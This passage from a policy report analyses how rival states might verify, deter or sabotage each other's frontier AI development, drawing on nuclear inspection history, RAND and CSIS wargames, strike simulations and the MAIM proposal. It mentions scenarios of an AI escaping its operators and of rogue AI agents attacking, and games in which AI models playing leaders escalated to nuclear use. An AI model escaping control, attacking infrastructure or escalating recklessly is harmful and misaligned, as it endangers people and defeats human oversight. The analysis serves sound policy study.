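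The penalty for a false accusation has to be set carefully. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Council may consider whether a state that abused its right to request an inspection should pay some of the cost. The Stockholm Document had no penalty and relied on quotas. In the earlier strike calculation, an agreed inspection meant a loss of 8 for A and only just broke even at 5 percent suspicion. A further penalty of 4 whenever A found nothing would add 3.8 to that loss on average at 5 percent suspicion, and A would stop requesting inspections. At 30 percent it would add 2.8, and inspecting would still be much better than striking.

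A small penalty would therefore discourage speculative inspections without stopping A from acting on a serious alarm. But the public embarrassment of finding nothing may be a far larger penalty than any in a treaty. A quota handles this better, because finding nothing is less embarrassing when A was entitled to the visit anyway.

These comparisons cannot separate the effects of the rules from those of the circumstances. The Stockholm inspections covered matters on which most governments were complying, while East-West relations were improving. North Korea had secrets that no quota would have made it willing to reveal. With only five cases, it is easy to find a feature that seems to explain the results. The quotas and deadlines are the most likely to have mattered, because they answered objections that hosts had made in 1963 and earlier.

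### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Baker's 2023 study was an early attempt to apply the record of nuclear verification to AI. He looked at rules on large-scale training that inspectors would check partly through mechanisms built into the chips. He concluded that, with substantial preparation, verification would raise no foreseeable difficulty worse than those that governments had already overcome for nuclear weapons.

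He considered the likely objections. B might not want to disclose where its data centers are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. B might object to letting foreigners near its secrets, but nearly every state with nuclear facilities accepts this. The cost should also be bearable, since the IAEA spent only about $150 million on verification in 2022. The main technical requirement was a way to check chips without exposing what they were computing, which nobody had yet perfected.

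The track record Baker relied on is good but limited. In each of three groups of treaties, on nonproliferation, arms limits and test bans, the strongest verification system has no known major failure, but these systems have faced few known attempts to cheat. Baker acknowledges that the stronger form of IAEA inspection, which lets inspectors visit almost any location at short notice, is nearly untested against secret weapons plants. The weaker form missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. It concentrated on sites that governments had declared, and B would be very unlikely to declare a secret training run.

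Later work has been less optimistic. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that AI is harder to inspect because inspectors must judge whether a capability is dangerous rather than whether a substance is present. They also point out that the rules for chemical inspections have largely stayed the same since 1997, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Vaynman and Volpe went further and rejected the IAEA as a model for AI. Baker himself later helped write the RAND study of six layers of verification, which relied much less on any one method.

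Staffing could also be a problem. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, by Andersson Sundén and colleagues' figures, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors didn't need that kind of expertise to use a tape measure, but they would need it to judge whether B's engineers are disguising a training run. B's engineers would also know the system far better than the inspectors.

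Part of Baker's argument holds despite these objections. The comparison with missiles is reasonable if A and B limit something countable, such as chips or the total compute in declared buildings. It is weaker if they try to regulate what a model can do, in which case the biological visits are the better guide.

Baker also observed that every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. Washington and Moscow used inspections for intermediate-range missiles before using them for long-range ones, and the IAEA gained wider powers only after its old ones had proved inadequate in Iraq. He recommended starting with a limited system for AI that governments could strengthen later. This is sensible, but the nuclear powers took 24 years to get from the failed talks of 1963 to the INF Treaty, and by Andersson Sundén and colleagues' estimate, AI would change at least twelve times over in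 that much time.

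## What exercises and simulations suggest about escalation

Researchers have asked former officials, AI experts, ordinary Americans and, recently, AI models to act out crises like the one between A and B. In the exercise closest to A's situation, many players wanted to sabotage a rival's AI system although they knew very little about it. People were more restrained in experiments on cyberattacks and lost drones. Judging by the published descriptions, none of these exercises tested an inspection, and in most of them nobody played B.

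### Cyber Surprise and the fear of losing access

RAND runs a series of short crisis games called "Day After AGI" exercises. Players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in an emergency. RAND says a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion, staff present options, and the players recommend what the president should do. Rich Girven, writing in a RAND newsletter, counted 52 runs across nine scenarios. Each run took two hours, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per run.

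The scenario closest to A's problem is Cyber Surprise. RAND ran it six times in 2025 with its own analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials, according to the newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*. In the scenario, American intelligence learns that China has an AI system called LING MAO that finds and repairs flaws in software. American spies have long used such flaws to get into Chinese networks, and they begin to lose that access. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturers, banks and telecommunications, and Taiwan's networks suffer crippling disruptions as a typhoon approaches. The evidence points to Beijing, but the attacks could have come from an AI system that has escaped its operators' control, or from someone exploiting the confusion.

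Many players wanted to sabotage LING MAO or use their remaining access before they lost it. Some suggested stealing the model, an option CNAS has also advised the United States to prepare in case China reaches AGI first. Yet the players had no reliable intelligence about what the Chinese system could do, or even how far comparable American models had progressed.

Because the same access can be used for spying or sabotage, some players who were about to lose access to China's networks began to treat what remained as a weapon. B could provoke that reaction just by fixing its software. A would presumably feel less pressure if it had another source of information that B could not cut off overnight, such as inspectors with an agreed right to visit.

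However, the scenario also put the players' country under attack, so they were not responding to suspicion alone. Recommending sabotage in a two-hour game is also much easier than ordering it in real life. The newsletter does not include a count of the players who favored sabotage.

### The same reports, opposite advice

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise about a calmer crisis, which RAND also ran six times. Players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has passed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks the government for support.

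The players recognized that they had to judge whether these technical claims were true. They wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether AGI would give its first owner a lasting advantage. Many of their recommendations were meant to help American companies move faster, for example through investment, looser energy rules and access to classified data.

The players' recommendations on China depended on their beliefs about AI. Those who expected the first state with AGI to gain a big advantage favored a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China.

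In terms of the earlier strike calculation, these players disagreed about both *L*, the size of the loss they feared, and *p*, the chance that the reports were right. An inspection could help them estimate *p* but could do little to clarify *L*, because nothing inside a data center can show whether AGI will bring lasting dominance. Two advisers could therefore accept the same inspectors' report and still disagree about whether to attack.

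RAND's players all advised one government, whereas teams in Intelligence Rising, a game by other researchers, represent rival governments and technology companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reports that, according to the game's developers, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a transformative system. The developers have become more concerned about this over time. Their conclusions draw on what facilitators observed in 43 games over four years, far more play than any single RAND scenario received, but facilitators' impressions do not show how often attacks happened. The finding is also in some tension with Burdette and Demelash's view that the leader is more likely to attack.

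The designers' assumptions can affect such results. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. When the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. That forecast may be reasonable, but because it came from the moderator, an invasion later in the game would have been weak evidence about what Chinese leaders would do.

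RAND has built another game, Breakwater, to study preventive attacks more directly. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) lists the questions the game is meant to explore: when competitors would use cyberattacks or force to slow a rival, how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND calls its results so far initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, so Breakwater is more useful for finding ideas to test than for estimating probabilities.

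### How much time sabotage would buy

Players who recommend sabotage assume it would work. A 2026 computer simulation of physical strikes on American and Chinese AI hardware suggests that extensive attacks would delay a country's progress toward superintelligence by roughly one to five years.

The simulation first sets the amount of compute a country would need to reach a given level of AI, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It then projects how much compute the country will have each month, subtracts whatever an attack would destroy or keep the country from adding, and calculates how long the attack would delay the country in reaching that level. The designer varied the share of compute destroyed, whether the attacker also hit chip factories, whether the strikes continued, and whether the victim gave its surviving chips to its leading AI company.

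Hitting data centers alone achieves little, even when the attacker destroys 90 percent of the victim's compute, because most of the chips the victim will later use have not yet been made. As a simplified example, suppose a country has 100 units of compute and will add 100 this year, 200 next year and 400 the year after. Without an attack, it would have 200 units after 12 months and 400 after 24. If a strike destroys 90 of its first 100 units but leaves its suppliers alone, it reaches 200 units 5.4 months late and 400 units 2.7 months late.

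Attacks on chip factories caused a peak delay almost ten times as long as attacks on data centers alone. But factory attacks work best early. By the time there is much evidence that a dangerous system is coming, the victim has already installed most of the chips it needs. Attacking both factories and data centers remains effective for longer. The longest delays came from repeatedly destroying new data centers as they opened, which would amount to a sustained war.

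The victim's response can undo much of this. If its government gives 90 percent of the surviving compute to the leading company, that nearly cancels out the effect of a combined attack on data centers and factories. After an attack on factories alone, the leading company could end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

These results depend on the assumptions that compute keeps growing very fast and that AI systems increasingly speed up their own improvement. Under the second assumption, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. If AI progress depended more on scarce chips and less on better algorithms, destroying the chips would cause a longer delay. The simulation covers only attacks on compute, so it leaves out the effects of losing key researchers or having a training run corrupted.

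Timing is the hardest part for A, because a strike gains the most time if it comes early, when A's evidence is weakest. A would also need to hit several dozen targets, so finding one secret training run would not make B easy to stop. By the earlier calculation, a strike would have to avert two thirds of the feared loss to break even, and a delay of a year or two would do that only if A used the time well. The simulation does not model leaders, so it can't show whether B would retaliate.

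### Retaliation for cyberattacks and lost drones

Experiments on other kinds of incident offer some evidence about retaliation. In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains* (2019), the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans about attacks that caused similar damage by different means. Respondents were less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack than after an attack with conventional weapons.

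In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg gave teams of national security professionals the same crisis, except that some teams lost a crewed aircraft and others lost a drone. The teams that lost a drone responded with less force. President Trump made a similar distinction in June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. He called off a planned strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be out of proportion.

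Lin-Greenberg's players had sent the aircraft, so their restraint suggests how A would react if B shot down A's drone over B's data center. It does not show how B would react to finding the drone there, and B might shoot more readily if it expected a mild response. Kreps and Schneider's respondents were closer to B's position, as citizens of the country under attack. If they were fairly calm about a damaging cyberattack, B's public might be calmer still about an intruder who only copied files. But B's leaders might see a threat to their most important AI project as much more serious than the immediate damage.

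Doubt about who is responsible for an attack also slows retaliation. A report on crisis exercises carried by The Republic of Agora (2025) describes scenarios in which players suspected China or Russia of an attack. The players wanted to stop the aggressor without starting a full-scale war, but held back because, as one said, "we are not sure who to impose costs against". Another saw a need to stall for time and act forcefully at the same time.

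RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games between June 2025 and April 2026 in which China exploits American anger about AI, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Here too, players struggled to work out who was responsible in time to respond usefully. Attribution was also a key need in the four runs that RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* describes, where the attackers were rogue AI agents.

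A covert inspection might therefore produce a slow response, giving both governments time to talk. Cyber Surprise suggests this is unreliable, because its players were just as unsure who had attacked them and many still wanted to sabotage LING MAO. Most likely, they wanted to act because they thought they had a deadline. Waiting for better evidence seems to risk little after an attack is over, but a lot if an opportunity is about to disappear. This explanation is a guess, since nobody appears to have run the same scenario with and without a deadline. If it is right, B would be less patient with an intruder it found during a training run, when waiting might mean losing the run.

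### Uncertainty about a rival's military AI

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes two tabletop exercises that the think tank ran in early 2023 to test whether not knowing a rival's AI capabilities changes how people handle a crisis. The 29 players all had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State.

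CSIS randomly divided the players into two groups and gave them nearly identical briefings, except that only one group learned how far Purple had built AI into its military and intelligence services. Purple followed a script, starting with a standoff, then launching missiles at Green's ally, and finally striking Green's own satellites, radars and airfields with conventional weapons. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a menu of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options.

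The two groups' choices in that round showed no statistically significant difference. Over 60 percent of players in each group combined several kinds of response. CSIS concluded that gaps in intelligence about a rival's algorithms make escalation more likely once fighting has started, but that AI is not inherently escalatory.

With only 29 players, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the two groups would behave alike. If the groups had 14 and 15 members, and three people in the first recommended something escalatory, ten in the second would have had to do the same for a standard small-sample test to find a significant difference. Uncertainty could have doubled the share of escalatory choices from 21 percent to 42 percent, and the exercise would probably not have shown a significant difference.

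The players' discussions are more useful for A than the statistics. Players who knew Purple's capabilities thought it essential to send more surveillance to the region, but worried that Purple's automated warning systems would misread it. Players who did not know them put more effort into diplomacy. They believed both countries would be safer if each understood the other's AI, though some feared that extra surveillance would undermine their attempts to calm the crisis.

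These players wanted to look more closely at a rival but feared how it would interpret that, which is the dilemma of a unilateral inspection. However, the script fixed Purple's moves in advance, so the game could not show whether their fear was justified.

### Games in which AI models play the leaders

AI models can play through a crisis hundreds of times in a few hours, which seems to solve the problem of small samples. Several researchers have found that the models escalate alarmingly. In Kenneth Payne's simulations, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games.

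League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They gave AI players a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue. In the first version, the countries carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, the analysts gave Red extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. In the third, they instructed Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

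The explicit goal may have caused the escalation. But League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their design differed from Payne's in at least two ways. Their players initially chose their own goals, and could write any move instead of picking from a menu. Other researchers blame the models' training data, which contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson propose separating these explanations with a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, varying the goals and the menu independently.

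Running more games does not remove a bias that the model brings to every game. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, the AI playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game, which suggests that the model was reproducing the historical record. League and Dawson also cite research in which models gave more government-friendly answers when prompted in the languages of countries with tight control of the press. An AI player might therefore describe Chinese policy differently in English and Mandarin.

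AI players can still suggest moves that human planners might overlook. In CSIS's *Red Kraken*, an AI agent playing China in a crisis over Taiwan first disrupted the contractors that supply the American military, then attacked the data that American software used to forecast demand and schedule cargo. That is a plausible tactic, but A cannot judge from a game how likely Chinese leaders are to use it. Researchers are also still testing whether an AI system can make a realistic opponent at all. Wolfe (2026) did so in *Playing the Adversary*, using a NATO crisis in the Arctic.

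Red's instructions affected the results, and the setup of games with human players may do the same. RAND gives its players an acute crisis and two hours to recommend a response, and League and Dawson note that wargames generally push people toward action more than real life does. That pressure may explain some of the willingness to sabotage LING MAO.

### The missing rival

| Exercise | Players | Runs | Who decided for the rival? |
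|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Surprise | RAND analysts, outside experts, some former officials | 6 | The scenario |
| Two Moonshots | People acting as American presidential advisers | 6 | The scenario |
| Societal Warfare | A mix that included former federal officials | 7 | The scenario |
| CSIS, 2023 | 29 national security professionals | 2 | A script |
| Intelligence Rising | Officials, academics and AI researchers, in the Paris game | 43 | Other players, plus the moderator |
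| League and Dawson | AI models | A few of each version | An AI model |

The RAND and CSIS exercises test how a state reacts to its rival's actions, without letting the rival react in turn. They can show how tempted the state would be to spy on or attack its rival, but they reveal much less about how the rival would respond, which determines whether an inspection leads to escalation.

Most of the human players in these exercises also played the American side. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* widens the range with 17 games held in Europe or based on European scenarios, but European players may be no better than Americans at predicting Beijing's reaction. Intelligence Rising includes a Chinese team, but its results still depend on who plays.

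The 52 runs are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they cover only nine invented crises. Every group that plays Cyber Surprise, for example, receives the same story. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on 26 games, some of them runs of Cyber Surprise, so adding up the totals in RAND's reports may count some games twice.

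Players in these games might be bolder than real leaders because they can't lose a real war or city, or calmer because they are not exhausted and frightened. It is unclear which of these effects is larger, so we can't correct the results by assuming that real governments would be a bit more cautious.

### An exercise that would test an inspection

A better exercise would have two teams of equal standing, and at least some of team B's players would be people who have advised the government they represent. The organizers would give team A the alarm about B's data center, which would have a 30 percent chance of being right. They would decide at random whether B was guilty and tell only team B.

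The organizers would also assign A's method at random: breaking into B's network, publicly demanding entry, or using a right to visit that B had accepted beforehand. Team B would see only what its security staff could see, so it could not be sure whether an intruder was spying or sabotaging. B would then choose freely how to respond, and judges who did not know whether B was guilty would score the response on a scale fixed before the first game.

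The game should continue after the inspection. If A finds nothing, the organizers should ask A's players how much their suspicion has fallen and whether they still want to strike. A search that leaves A as suspicious as before has little value, even if B reacts calmly.

The main obstacle is the number of runs needed. Suppose B retaliates in 30 percent of runs after one method and 60 percent after another. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the organizers would need about 42 runs for each method, or 126 for all three. That is more than twice the 52 runs Girven counted across RAND's nine scenarios.

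A cheaper version could drop team A and show several hundred former officials a written account of one method of inspection, chosen at random. It would not show how each side reacts to the other's moves, but it would put every participant in B's position. B could be innocent in half the accounts, to test whether a government with nothing to hide would retaliate just as strongly.

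## Proposals to deter rivals by threatening sabotage

Many players in RAND's Cyber Surprise game wanted to sabotage a rival's AI system. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that real governments would want to do the same, and that their shared fear of sabotage could help keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the research group Center for AI Safety, Schmidt once ran Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

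### How the threat would work

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base their argument on the dangers of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. If only one state had it, that state could design new weapons much faster than anyone else, and some of them might defeat its rivals' nuclear forces. The state could also lose control of the system. Either outcome would endanger other countries, so they would have a reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence without knowing which outcome was more likely.

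They see the greatest danger in an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation builds the next. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a recursion could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody could close.

A government that wanted to stop a rival from rushing to build superintelligence would begin by spying on the rival's AI projects. It could then secretly degrade a training run, launch open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centers. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* also lists the energy infrastructure that training depends on as a possible target. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope such attacks would rarely be needed, because a state that expects sabotage has less reason to rush.

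Under MAD, a state attacks only after its rival has attacked, but under MAIM it attacks before the rival's AI system is finished. Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this reverses the lesson of nuclear deterrence. He thinks MAD kept the peace because neither side could strike first and escape retaliation, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal means of enforcement.

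Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ, and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They wrote in September 2025, before the second, much larger war with Iran, and the comparison now looks more like a warning about escalation.

MAIM also includes measures meant to keep the threats from causing a war. Rivals would tell each other which projects they could not tolerate and would develop forms of sabotage short of bombing. They would build data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill few civilians. They would also avoid fortifying these sites in ways a rival might see as preparation for a bid for dominance. They would watch each other and, where possible, agree on transparency and verification.

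### Why the threat depends on inspection

A threat to sabotage dangerous projects restrains B only if A can tell them from harmless ones. Suppose sabotage would do B 100 units of damage, and A sabotages every site it suspects. If A catches 80 percent of dangerous training runs and wrongly suspects 10 percent of innocent sites, B's expected loss is 80 if it starts a dangerous run and 10 if it does not, so the threat gives B an incentive of 70 to behave. If A catches only half the dangerous runs and suspects 40 percent of innocent sites, the incentive falls to 10, because B is nearly as likely to be sabotaged when it is innocent. With the error rates Kimpson and colleagues found for their simulated power meter, the incentive would be 95.

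Under the simplest version of MAIM, A would get its information by unilateral inspection, mainly spying. Hendrycks and Khoja think intelligence agencies need little encouragement to do this, since they already spy on rivals' technology. Hendrycks and Khoja would like agreed measures to supplement spying later, such as checks on where chips are and AI-assisted inspections of data centers. They argue that governments won't hurry to accept such measures without a strong reason, which the fear of sabotage could supply.

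The Cold War gives this argument some support, since Washington and Moscow accepted inspectors while aiming thousands of warheads at each other. But those inspections left each side able to retaliate. Under MAIM, A threatens to attack B's data centers, yet B is expected to let A inspect them and to leave them exposed to attack. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, B would refuse if the inspectors' findings made an attack too easy.

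Spying could also count as sabotage. In a reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's critical article, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, someone who apparently worked on the MAIM paper suggests that stealing a model's weights is arguably a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two states. On that view, a spy who copies a rival's model to find out how dangerous it is has already attacked the rival, even if the rival's computers keep running normally.

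### Poor visibility

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold expands on the difficulty of observing a rival's AI progress. The article appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. A government can count chips and data centers, but a better algorithm may matter more. American officials said that DeepSeek's R1 model surprised them in January 2025, even though the US government had been following Chinese AI for years. Progress might also come too quickly for spies to report it, or be spread across too many laboratories for them to cover.

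Arnold imagines the United States discovering that China is stockpiling advanced chips. Washington concludes that China is surging ahead and starts carrying out its sabotage plans, but China is actually preparing a nationwide cloud service. If Washington instead missed a real breakthrough, China might reach superintelligence first. A rival could make either mistake more likely by spreading false information about its progress.

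If B fears that A is about to mistakenly decide to sabotage its data centers, B may want to attack A's first. Spying on B to prevent surprises could also increase this fear, because A can use what it learns about B's progress to speed up its own.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They argue that poor visibility would push frightened governments toward rash attacks anyway, and that MAIM would at least give them transparency measures and a graduated set of responses. A would indeed be suspicious without the doctrine, but a government that has prepared sabotage and declared it legitimate will find it easier to act on a false alarm. A and B could also adopt the transparency measures without threatening each other's data centers.

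### Unclear red lines

AI improves in small steps, so a state can advance without ever giving its rival an obvious moment to act, as a nuclear launch would. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem". They also point out that most people regard training AI as normal business and bombing data centers as outrageous. For MAIM to work, governments would have to start treating some training runs as acts of war.

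Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a line such as "AGI" would be too vague. They instead propose the intelligence recursion, in which a huge fleet of AI systems designs its successors without human help. Another critic, David Abecassis, objected that a recursion might take only days or weeks, too quickly for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections it would take months or years, and that better transparency would let states choose an earlier line with a wider safety margin.

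A recursion is easier to define than AGI, but A would struggle to detect one. From outside the building, chips running AI systems that do research look much like chips running chatbots for customers. The human share of research could also shrink for years, with no clear day when it reached zero. A would probably need a well-placed informant, or inspectors allowed to see how B's laboratory uses its computers.

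Hendrycks and Khoja add that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws also rely on loose words such as "reasonable". But everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas A might not notice a recursion. Courts can also settle disagreements about what is reasonable, but no court can settle one between A and B.

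### Whether sabotage would deter anyone

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary on the MAIM paper, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise what may be the hardest objection to answer. If state A threatens to sabotage state B's AI program, B loses the program if it gives in, and also if it ignores the threat and A attacks. B may as well continue and hope that A does not attack.

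The strength of this objection depends on how much B still has to spend. Suppose finishing would be worth 100 to B, and A's sabotage would succeed 80 percent of the time. If B still has to spend 30, carrying on is worth −10 on average, so B does better to stop. If B has only 10 left to spend, carrying on is worth 10, and if it has nothing left to spend, carrying on is worth 20, so B carries on in both cases. The threat is therefore most effective early, when B has committed little and A is least likely to know what B is planning.

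A could deter B even late in the program by threatening to destroy something besides the AI project. In the example with no costs left, the extra damage would have to exceed 25. But such a threat would be much more like an ordinary threat of war.

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that the attacks would work, because B could rebuild, move training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. In the simulation of physical strikes described earlier, even extensive attacks caused a delay of roughly one to five years. Rehman and colleagues argue that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. The simulation involved only several dozen targets, but the number of targets depends on whether A would also have to destroy chip factories, power plants and smaller computing sites.

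According to Hendrycks and Khoja, MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop B. The threat would force B to spend money on protection, slowing its research, and might steer it away from the riskiest methods. They also argue that if B continued despite several warnings and refused to be open about its work, A would learn that B's intentions were hostile. But this behavior would not prove hostility, since B might fortify a harmless commercial project simply because A had threatened to sabotage it.

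They also want small acts of sabotage to signal A's growing alarm, and say that MAIM would work even if B could not tell who was responsible. These claims are hard to reconcile, because an anonymous attack can slow B down without B learning what A wants. Large training runs break down so often that B might even mistake the sabotage for a faulty chip.

### Escalation between nuclear powers

A state threatened with sabotage can threaten retaliation, which may deter its rival from carrying out the sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China would have to consider that risk before sabotaging an American AI project, and its leaders might decide that American dominance was less frightening than nuclear war. A missile strike on the project would be more dangerous than a cyberattack.

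Hendrycks and Khoja's own example of the power grid is a problem for their argument. If the American threat deters cyberattacks on infrastructure, it should also help deter sabotage of American data centers. They could plausibly answer that China would take a bigger risk to prevent its own subjugation than to cause a blackout. But that would make MAIM most believable when leaders are most afraid, which is also when they are most likely to misread each other.

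They also argue that seeking total dominance through superintelligence can be an act of war, and that sabotage can be a form of self-defense. They expect international norms to adapt as governments come to understand the danger. Norms did adapt to spy satellites, but those satellites didn't damage anything, as sabotage would. Under existing law, a growing capability is not an armed attack, and B would presumably deny that it wanted to dominate anyone.

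An understanding between the United States and China would not necessarily restrain a third country. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leading countries' AI systems.

### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes an alternative he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also gather as much information as they could about AI progress, keep investing so as not to fall far behind, and prepare their societies to withstand attacks and accidents. He also proposes protecting the AI industry by hiding, dispersing and hardening parts of it, and by keeping the means to retaliate.

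Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and to be much stronger in some fields than in others, so B would never gain complete superiority at a single moment. A would then have little reason to strike. But if Hendrycks is right about a rapid recursion, a promise not to strike could be disastrous for A. Neither forecast is certain, and inspectors could only partly settle the question, because slow progress this year does not rule out a sudden jump next year.

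If both countries follow the plan and hide and disperse their AI facilities, each will also find it harder to learn about the other's. Agreed access could partly make up for this, though B would be reluctant to show inspectors sites it had spent money to hide.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. They describe this as a way to avoid disaster as AGI is developed, rather than to win the race or slow it down. In nuclear strategy, a country that can ride out an attack does not have to launch its missiles at the first warning. Similarly, a country that could survive a rival reaching AGI first would have more time to check whether an alarm was real.

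In the earlier strike calculation, a strike was better than doing nothing only if A had more than a 20 percent chance of being right. If better defenses halved the loss that A feared, the threshold would rise to 40 percent, and A's 30 percent chance of being right would no longer justify a strike. A could build those defenses without B's permission or any new information about B.

Other writers dispute that second place would be so bad. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries that handle AI accidents and misuse well could overtake the winner of the initial sprint. CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* takes a view close to Fearon's, arguing for restraint on the grounds that nuclear deterrence keeps the United States secure and that China's pursuit of AI dominance is not an existential threat.

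Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher option, in which the leading state promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortifies its AI projects and deliberately obscures its progress. They call it risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear lines and good communication. The three approaches give nearly opposite advice about data centers:

| | MAIM | Resilient Equilibrium | Massive retaliation |
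|---|---|---|---|
| A state's own data centers | Leave them vulnerable, away from cities | Disperse, hide and harden them | Harden them |
| Information for the rival | Transparency and verification | Public assurances about not attacking | As little as possible |
| Threat to the rival | Sabotage before it gains dominance | Retaliation if it attacks | Massive retaliation if it attacks |

A covert inspection would be most dangerous under a policy of massive retaliation, because B would have promised a severe response to sabotage and could easily mistake a spy for a saboteur.

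Which approach makes sense depends partly on what each government wants. In Root's single-round game of mutual sabotage, a deal to cooperate would need penalties as well as inspections, because each side would cheat even if it knew the other was behaving. But if leaders fear that the race itself could lead to war or an uncontrollable AI system, each may prefer mutual restraint even to winning, and race only because it expects the other to race. Reliable inspections could then give each side much of the assurance it needs to hold back, without a threat of sabotage.

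### The CNAS study and its headlines

Jacob Stokes's CNAS study, *Superpowers and AGI*, brought the idea of attacking data centers to a wider public in August 2026. Stokes assumed for the sake of argument that AGI was imminent or already existed, and used what he called informed speculation to consider how the United States and China might behave.

None of the nine recommendations in the executive summary calls for a strike. They include the exercise and the preparations to steal Chinese technology mentioned earlier, and diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI. The part of Stokes's advice closest to inspection is his call for "a technically sophisticated way to track inputs to AGI" and the performance of leading systems.

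He did, however, write that Washington should consider extreme measures if China was close to AGI, including preventive strikes on the data centers that train and run the system. He also warned that strikes could lead to a general war. At an online event on September 3, he said that the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such actions. It is sensible to assess this before a crisis, and the evidence about what can be seen from outside suggests that the agencies would need more than satellites can provide.

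Press accounts made the study sound more like a plan of attack. Wilkins (2026), *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, had a fairly accurate headline but opened by saying Stokes's idea was to "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens". Wilkins then reported that a state lagging behind in AGI *could* try to sabotage the leader. TechRadar quoted the same passage but wrote that Stokes said the United States *should* do it. Its headline began with "Bomb", although the article quoted Stokes calling missiles and bombs "the most dangerous" option. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, presented an option to consider as a proposal. The entry does not represent the OECD's official view.

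The headlines exaggerated, but a former White House official had in fact asked his government to consider bombing a nuclear-armed rival because of what its computers might produce. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called strikes based on how China might use its data centers "the height of recklessness".

### How the study sounded in China

Global Times, a combative newspaper owned by the Chinese Communist Party, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure indistinguishable from terrorism. In an editorial, it stressed that CNAS has close ties to the US government, noting that it was co-founded by Kurt Campbell, who later coordinated Indo-Pacific policy at the White House. It warned that the global digital order would collapse if any country's supercomputers, chip plants or power grids could become a "strategic threat". It added that China would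 not let the "fantasy" succeed.

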